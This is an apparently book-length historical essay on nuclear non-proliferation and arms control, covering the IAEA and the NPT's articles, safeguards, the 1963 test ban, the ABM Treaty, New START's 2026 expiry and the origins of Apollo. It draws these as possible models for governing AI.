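Many poorer countries joined the International Atomic Energy Agency because it promised technical assistance, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation's (2024) discussion of a history of the agency. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first but did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. It also saw a chance for political influence and backed India and other developing countries when they opposed inspection. Many of those governments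 warned against "atomic colonialism", a phrase that *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* quotes from the negotiations.

Some proposals for governing AI now take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Eighty-two states attended the final conference on its statute and seventy signed it on 26 October 1956, according to *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency*, a law review article. The statute, quoted in the International Information Programs' *International Atomic Energy Agency Fact Sheet*, required the agency to promote atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its help for military purposes. At first the agency could inspect only the projects it had assisted and any others that governments chose to submit.

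Governments promoted civilian nuclear technology much faster than they developed inspections for it. The United States supplied research reactors to dozens of countries, including Iran, Israel and Pakistan. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

### The exchange, article by article

The treaty of 1968 turned this patchwork into a general rule. The text that the UN's disarmament office publishes, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, contains these main commitments:

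| Article | Commitment | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Give nuclear weapons to nobody, and help no other country to make them | The five nuclear-weapon states |
| II | Never make, receive or acquire nuclear weapons | All other parties |
| III | Accept IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material | All other parties |
| III | Export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards | All parties |
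| IV | Share civil nuclear technology as fully as possible | All parties |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm | All parties |
| X | Give three months' notice and reasons before leaving | Any party that withdraws |

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and no state that first tested later can qualify. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992.

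The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Article III required the original non-nuclear members to start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring it into effect within eighteen months of starting talks. Article VI, on disarmament, sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Diplomats usually describe it as the five nuclear powers' promise to disarm, though its wording covers "each of the Parties" and also mentions a treaty on general disarmament.

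Articles IV and X together leave a gap that lets a country lawfully build an enrichment plant, learn to run it under inspection, and then withdraw from the treaty by announcing that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The country itself judges whether they have. The 1946 consultants had feared this kind of breakout.

### Why Washington and Moscow wanted the same treaty

Ireland had campaigned at the United Nations since 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of the bomb, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. It made little progress until the two superpowers took it up for reasons of their own. China's first test, in October 1964, showed that even a poor country could build the bomb.

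Moscow worried most about West Germany. American officials were then promoting a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and mixed crews from several NATO countries, partly to keep the West Germans from wanting their own bomb. Soviet negotiators would not accept a treaty that allowed this force. Washington also wanted to limit the number of nuclear states, because an ally with a bomb could start a war that drew in the United States and would have less need to listen to American advice.

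By the end of 1966 the United States had given up on the proposed NATO nuclear fleet. The Soviet Union tolerated American bombs on allied soil as long as Americans controlled them. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by accepting the treaty. Neither had planned to give nuclear weapons to other states, and a rule against new nuclear states protected the position both already held. Security rivalry explains this cooperation reasonably well, because each superpower feared what its rival's allies, and its own, might do with a bomb. The draft treaty also avoided the problem that had defeated the 1946 plans, because neither side had to disarm first or let the other inspect its weapons plants.

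### What the other states got

The 1967 drafts of the treaty left the safeguards article blank and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Over the next few months, governments without the bomb negotiated better terms. Mexico and others pressed for binding articles on disarmament and civil technology. Italy objected to a permanent treaty, so the negotiators provided for a conference after twenty-five years to decide how long the treaty would last.

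West Germany and Japan, along with their nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets. President Lyndon Johnson tried to reassure them in December 1967 by offering to open American civil plants to the same inspections. The negotiators also wrote into Article III that safeguards must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of the parties. The preamble refers to instruments at "certain strategic points", meaning that inspectors would monitor selected places in a plant rather than roam around it. Industry lobbying helped to determine how much inspectors could see, though not whether there would be a treaty.

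Many governments also wanted assurance about their neighbours. A country may prefer that nobody in its region has the bomb but still build one if it suspects the others will. A shared promise with inspections lets all of them go without one. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain added a pledge to seek immediate help from the Security Council for any non-nuclear member of the treaty that faced a nuclear attack. India considered this worthless, since each of the three could veto the Council's response.

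American allies had better protection, which came from their alliances rather than the treaty, but the United States could threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme, and arranged to buy a French plant that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's power reactors and its wider relationship with the United States, whose troops were defending it. South Korea cancelled the order early in 1976. Taiwan, also a party to the treaty, came under similar pressure in the 1970s. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of continuing weapons work, and the United States made the government shut down its largest research reactor.

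Other allies took their time. West Germany signed in late 1969, after a change of government, and ratified in 1975. Japan waited until 1976.

### How safeguards work, and what Iraq hid

Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A government reports how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds, receives and ships out. Inspectors compare the books with the plant, measure samples, and fix seals and cameras to stores that nobody should open between visits. They then work out whether anything is missing:

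Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because material sticks in pipes and every measurement has some error. Inspectors look for a gap too large for these causes to explain. They compare it with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material nearly ready for use in a weapon, inspectors aim to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

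A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore depend heavily on seals, cameras and frequent visits. They have no power to stop the government itself from stealing plutonium. They report to the IAEA's board, which can refer the country to the Security Council.

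Iraq exposed a different weakness. It had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go wherever they wished. They discovered a huge secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic machines like those of the Manhattan Project, and documents on bomb design. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

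Iraq's accounts of its declared material had been broadly accurate, but they omitted most of the secret programme and so did not reveal it. The IAEA had the legal power to demand "special inspections" elsewhere, but it had never used it to look for a hidden plant.

The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model for an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it must also describe its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle, its production of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter other places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of enrichment, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It remains voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in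 2021 after doing so for several years under a 2015 deal with the major powers.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026): Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

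Six countries have built their first bombs since Kennedy spoke, counting South Africa, which later destroyed its own. Only one, North Korea, had joined the treaty beforehand. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's success than it seems, because governments that wanted the bomb had good reason not to sign. Kennedy's numbers are also a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and warnings of that period tended to count the countries that could build a bomb, whether or not they wanted one.

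Alliances explain much of this restraint. Many of the states most able to build a bomb in the 1960s, such as West Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, had American protection. But Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and neutral Sweden gave up a serious weapons programme without any formal guarantee. Cost probably discouraged governments that felt only mildly threatened, but it did not stop Pakistan or North Korea, which were both poor.

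Nearly every country joined the treaty, so there is no good comparison group for measuring its effect. South Korea and Taiwan continued secret weapons work after signing and stopped because of American pressure. The treaty seems to have helped by making that work a violation and giving American officials a rule to cite that applied to nearly every country. For a country such as Sweden, which was already losing interest in the bomb, the treaty offered a way to settle the argument at home and some confidence that its neighbours would also forgo the bomb. It did much less where leaders thought their survival depended on having one.

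India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. India objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without, though it also had a nuclear-armed rival in China. India's 1974 nuclear explosion led the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agree common export rules. In 2008, at the United States' urging, the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not put all their nuclear plants under safeguards. This gave India access to much of the civil nuclear trade that other countries had given up the bomb to get. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and the United States has not seriously pressed it to give them up since 1969.

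North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it declared. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. After that deal collapsed, it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

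### Unequal terms, and the treaty in 2026

The states that agreed not to build the bomb complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament. In 1995 they gave up their best means of pressure by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely, when they could have extended it for a fixed period and made its survival depend on progress. The nine nuclear states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited by Geo News, far below the peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s. But the United States and Russia made most of the cuts through agreements with each other, and the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

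Article II has reached the fourth step of traction, enforcement, though it is enforced imperfectly. Article VI has remained at the third step, adoption, since 1970 because nobody can make the nuclear powers carry it out.

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and issue a final document only if all of them agree. They last agreed on one in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. The immediate cause was a sentence stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on naming Iran, according to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to be named, and objected that negotiators had deleted an earlier passage condemning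 American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to a decision.

In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames the conference's failure on a habit of letting one regional dispute decide the outcome. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had seized. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that Iran was the main cause this time but suggests that the talks might have failed for another reason anyway.

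The drafting history gives some support to Chatham House. The five recognised nuclear powers accused one another of arms build-ups and secret tests, but Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations' account, the first draft mentioned a successor to New START, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and a halt in making bomb material, but the last draft mentioned none of these. The rivals still shared the interest that had brought the United States and the Soviet Union together in 1967.

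Members remain bound by the treaty when a conference fails. Earlier conferences failed too, in 1980, 1990 and 2005, and members stayed. The larger danger is in Iran, where safeguards have partly stopped working. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon followed. The agency has since lost track of the enriched uranium at the damaged sites and has been unable to resume its checks there. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

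Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told its board that his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites, according to *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, a report by Iran's Mehr News Agency. His argument is self-serving, since Iran breached its obligations before it was bombed. But an enemy could also use what inspectors learn to choose targets. Soviet leaders faced the same trade-off between transparency and security in 1946.

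Iranian politicians now openly discuss leaving the treaty. Manuchehr Mottaki, a member of parliament and former foreign minister, claimed that all 290 members would back withdrawal if the supreme leader agreed (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*). The current foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and was keeping its commitments. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal, its membership and its obligation to admit inspectors would both end three months later.

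## Limits the superpowers placed on themselves: the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile defence treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly limited countries that had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their own programmes. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, and in 1972 they agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles. Both agreements restricted work on which the two countries' armed forces had been spending heavily, and neither involved inspectors.

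### Fallout and the yearly number of inspections

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The Nuclear Museum calls the test the worst radiological disaster in American history. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in milk and in children's teeth, and protests against testing grew in many countries. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests and opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban.

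The hardest problem was underground testing. Aircraft can collect debris from an explosion in the air without entering the country responsible, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. A small underground explosion may be detectable only as a tremor, and seismologists at the time could not reliably distinguish it from a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to its records of the talks. At other times his negotiators would accept none.

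The Soviet Union ended the pause in testing in August 1961, and in October it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Its delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, argued that the United States was ahead in weapons development and that his country could not let it keep the advantage. Most of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to test in the atmosphere too, and the United States did so over the Pacific from April to November 1962. Kennedy worried about the publicity, but according to the minutes of the meeting where he approved the series, everyone else there seemed to think that radiation in milk was "no real problem".

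In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war for almost two weeks. In the letters that ended the crisis, both leaders called for new efforts at arms control. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that he would accept inspections after all. He believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four a year. Dean, who had spoken informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten. Early in 1963 the Americans came down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three. Khrushchev complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three on the understanding that the United States would agree, and that the American refusal had made him look foolish.

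An example with invented figures shows how much more effective seven inspections a year would have been than three. Suppose instruments record 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of which are secret tests. Inspectors who pick three sites at random have a 27 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and with seven visits the chance rises to 53 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the likeliest sites, though they might still find nothing when they got there. Seven visits would have deterred cheating noticeably better than three, but that difference looks small compared with what a ban on all tests might have achieved. Kennedy still found it hard to compromise because he needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators already thought seven visits were too few.

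During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's first offer to settle took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. So in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington, the "hotline", which opened that August. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The hotline limited no weapons and required no verification, so neither government gave anything up by agreeing to it. The same is true of the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026.

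### Why exempting underground tests worked

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that senior negotiators would meet in Moscow, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In July Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. When the talks opened on 15 July, he ruled out even the two or three inspections he had offered before. The Americans and British had drafted a limited ban the previous August, and the three governments agreed on a text within two weeks. The United States dropped a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a right to withdraw.

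The negotiators removed the need for inspections on Soviet territory by leaving underground tests out of the ban, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Each country could monitor the air, the sea and space with its own aircraft, ships and instruments, and a few days after the treaty took effect the United States launched satellites to look for explosions from orbit. The exemption also reduced the temptation to cheat, because governments could legally test new warheads underground.

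The exemption helped Kennedy at home as well. Officials assured the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that the treaty did not prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war and that underground experiments could continue. The chiefs then reported no major problems with it. According to the State Department, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August 1963, before the Senate voted. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

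Fallout declined sharply after 1963, although France and China refused to sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Testing did not decline, and the United States carried out roughly two-thirds of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing. The National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders, which the treaty forbade. Both governments avoided criticising each other in public over possible breaches, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

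Supporters of a full ban had hoped it would soon follow. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. In 1991 other countries tried to extend the 1963 treaty to underground tests, but the United States said it would block any such amendment, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Governments completed a comprehensive ban in 1996. By Russia's count, 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it, but it is still not in force because certain named countries, including the United States, must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023 to restore what it calls "balance" with the United States, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

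Both countries have nevertheless refrained from nuclear explosions since the early 1990s. President Trump put this restraint in doubt in October 2025, when he ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant explosions at all. Small underground tests remain the hardest to detect. In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026).

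### How a defence can speed up an arms race

A government that feels safe only if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack will respond to a rival's missile defences by building more missiles. Suppose it wants to be sure that 100 of its warheads would reach their targets. If the rival's defences can stop 50, the government needs at least 150. It cannot be sure how well the defences work, so it plans for the worst and builds perhaps 200. The rival then wants a larger defence.

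Even a poor missile defence can make a crisis more dangerous. Against 1,000 incoming missiles, a system that stops 100 is almost useless. But if its owner attacks first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the same system might stop the remaining 100. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each may fear that it will lose the power to retaliate if it waits.

American officials reached this view before Soviet leaders did. In June 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would fuel the arms race. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought that defending one's country was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. The Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow.

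The American programme soon met opposition at home. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and in 1968 and 1969 residents of several suburbs protested against having them nearby. Prominent scientists warned that decoys would fool the radars and that the interceptors' own explosions would blind them. President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities to protect missile silos instead. In August 1969 his plan survived in the Senate only on the vice president's casting vote. Nixon defended it partly as something to trade in negotiations, which began that November.

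### What the 1972 agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
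|---|---|---|
| Missile defence sites | 2, reduced to 1 in 1974 | 2, reduced to 1 in 1974 |
| Interceptors | 200, reduced to 100 in 1974 | 200, reduced to 100 in 1974 |
| Launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The ABM Treaty also banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space, and restricted the large radars that a nationwide defence would need. Because these radars take years to build, restricting them protected each side against the other suddenly deploying a nationwide defence.

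Negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by relying on national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to monitor a rival from outside its territory. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile bases since 1960. Analysts could count silos, submarines under construction and large radars in the photographs, but not missiles in a warehouse, so the interim agreement limited launchers rather than missiles. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and a joint commission met to discuss suspected violations. The superpowers probably needed less trust because each could check the other's weapons for itself, although *Cold War to Code War* (2024), a blog post by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, describes this system as a foundation of trust between them.

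Satellites also revealed a serious violation in 1983, when the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty had therefore reached enforcement, the fourth step of traction, although this took six years from the radar's discovery.

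### The warheads left out

The interim agreement limited launchers just as their number was becoming a poor measure of strength. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

Both governments proposed limits on MIRVs in 1970, each on terms the other was sure to refuse. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, but demanded inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any MIRVs, offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. The Americans had no means of checking a ban on production. The American military wanted MIRVs anyway, both to hit more targets and to overwhelm Soviet defences. The second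 reason largely disappeared when the ABM Treaty limited those defences, but the programme continued.

The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. By common estimates, the Soviet long-range force grew from about 2,500 warheads in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, while the American force grew from fewer than 6,000 to more than 10,000. MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, but a single missile with ten warheads might destroy several. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the talks for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of MIRVs would mean.

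### What made the agreements possible

Explanations of these treaties usually include four conditions: rough parity, doubts about the weapons concerned, verification from a distance, and leaders who had been frightened. Only verification from a distance clearly applies to both treaties. It affected whether the two governments agreed and what they limited, since they chose activities they could observe and left out underground tests and warheads, which they could not.

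Parity between the superpowers explains the 1972 treaty better than the 1963 test ban. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States, and neither government could expect to win a race to build missile defences. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many long-range weapons as the Soviet Union. But both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so neither urgently needed another.

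Fear did more to bring about the 1963 test ban than the 1972 missile defence treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed the ban soon after the Cuban missile crisis, and they linked the two in their letters. Nixon and Brezhnev had other reasons to sign in 1972. Nixon was facing an election and a Congress reluctant to pay for missile defence, while Brezhnev wanted recognition as an equal and had just seen Nixon visit China.

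Doubts about whether the weapon worked were strongest for missile defence. Atmospheric nuclear tests worked, but underground tests could replace most of them without the fallout. Public anger had made atmospheric testing politically damaging. That explains why the 1963 treaty banned atmospheric tests but allowed underground ones better than it explains the treaty's timing, since people had protested for years while the talks failed. The military and the weapons laboratories had enough influence to keep their underground programme but not to prevent the treaty.

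This history supports a sceptical reading, in which the superpowers banned only what neither much wanted. The Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban once they knew that underground testing would continue. The United States opened its single permitted missile defence site, in North Dakota, in 1975. The day after the site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it.

But the Joint Chiefs had pressed for atmospheric tests as recently as 1962, and the Soviet Union had used such tests to develop its largest bombs. Each government also had reason to want a missile defence if its rival was going to have one, and without the ABM Treaty neither could have been confident that the other would stop. The treaty later restrained governments that did want defences. After President Reagan announced a programme of space-based defences in 1983, Congress insisted that the programme's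 tests comply with a strict reading of the treaty. The sceptics are right that neither agreement slowed the growth of offensive arsenals, but they are less persuasive about missile defence, because a later president had to leave the treaty to build the system he wanted.

### After the treaties

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and, the day after it took effect, abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade defences, including a nuclear-powered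 cruise missile, and described them as a response to the American withdrawal. Lamb and Grego (2026) warn in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that larger American defences would provoke a buildup of warheads.

The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defences over about seventy years, yet no system has demonstrated that it could stop even one warhead in the conditions of a nuclear attack, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Trump's programme, Golden Dome, is supposed to include satellites that ram missiles shortly after launch. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited these interceptors, which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) identifies as the programme's most contentious part.

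Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. From 1991 the two countries capped warheads as well as launchers, which required the inspections that Khrushchev had rejected. The last of these treaties, New START (2010), allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to eighteen inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and Putin argued that it could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits.

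New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept. He called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026. China has more than 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each. The three countries lack the rough parity that made SALT I possible, and China says it refuses to negotiate because its arsenal is smaller.

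For a few days a temporary arrangement seemed possible. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but a Kremlin spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. By August, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), there was no dialogue on the subject and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

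Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without a timetable or plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that a formal dialogue between the three countries, Britain and France has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010.

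Smaller measures may have better prospects. The United States and Russia still follow several Cold War agreements on reducing nuclear risks, including one to give advance notice of missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending advance notice to all three countries, including China, and a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, the old New START figure. China might accept this limit because it would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. Without formal verification, however, the arrangement could become unstable.

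## Project Apollo: a national priority built on prestige

Project Apollo, the American programme that landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969, had little direct military or commercial use. President Kennedy chose it in the early 1960s mainly to beat the Soviet Union at something the whole world would notice. It cost $25.4 billion. At its height it took more than half the budget of NASA, the civilian space agency, which in turn took more than 4 per cent of all federal spending.

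### Sputnik and a reluctant president

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It did little except transmit a radio signal, but the rocket that carried it was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so Americans had reason to fear that Soviet warheads could soon reach them. Sputnik fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well, since it surprised most officials and the public at about the same time. Politicians still invoke Sputnik when a rival's technology surprises them, most recently in AI.

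President Eisenhower tried to calm the country by saying the satellite had not raised his apprehensions "one iota". Secret photographs from spy planes had given him a better idea of Soviet strength than his critics had. His advisers had set up the American satellite project on condition that it did not interfere with work on military missiles, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. One official told him that the Soviet Union had done the United States a favour, because a satellite that passed over other countries without protest set a precedent for American spy satellites.

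The Democrats, who controlled Congress, had more to gain from public alarm. An aide advised Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, that the issue could unite the party and make him president, and Johnson opened hearings in November. In December an American rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras. Eisenhower then proposed a civilian space agency, partly to keep the armed services from running the whole effort, and signed the law creating NASA in July 1958.

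Sputnik led the United States to create NASA but not to start a Moon landing programme. In December 1960 Eisenhower's scientific advisers told him that a landing might cost $26 billion to $38 billion, and he refused to pay for it. NASA's share of federal spending in the 1961 fiscal year was still below 1 per cent.

### Six weeks in 1961

Kennedy had attacked the Republicans' record on space in his campaign, but he took office without a plan of his own. The political scientist John Logsdon writes that Kennedy's early signals were ambiguous even about whether NASA would keep running a large programme. In March 1961 NASA asked for an extra $308 million, and Kennedy approved $126 million. He was willing to pay for bigger rockets, but American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* describes him as unwilling to commit the country to a much larger space programme.

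On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Johnson, by then his vice president, whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He suggested a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it.

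The effects of Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs are hard to separate because both humiliated the United States in the same week. NASA's analysis treats Gagarin's flight as the cause of the decision to go to the Moon and the Bay of Pigs as a possible cause. The White House had begun discussing how to respond to Gagarin before the invasion, so Kennedy would probably have acted without it. The defeat in Cuba may have made him want a bigger response.

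Wernher von Braun, who had built rockets for Nazi Germany before building them for NASA, gave Johnson the clearest answer. The Soviet Union could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, whereas the American one-man capsule weighed 3,900 pounds. The Soviets could therefore launch a small orbiting laboratory that year, while the United States would have to wait until 1964. But landing a crew on the Moon and bringing it home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one. Neither country had such a rocket, so the Soviet head start would matter least if the United States chose this hardest goal. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's deputy head, Dryden, also saw no chance of winning with a laboratory.

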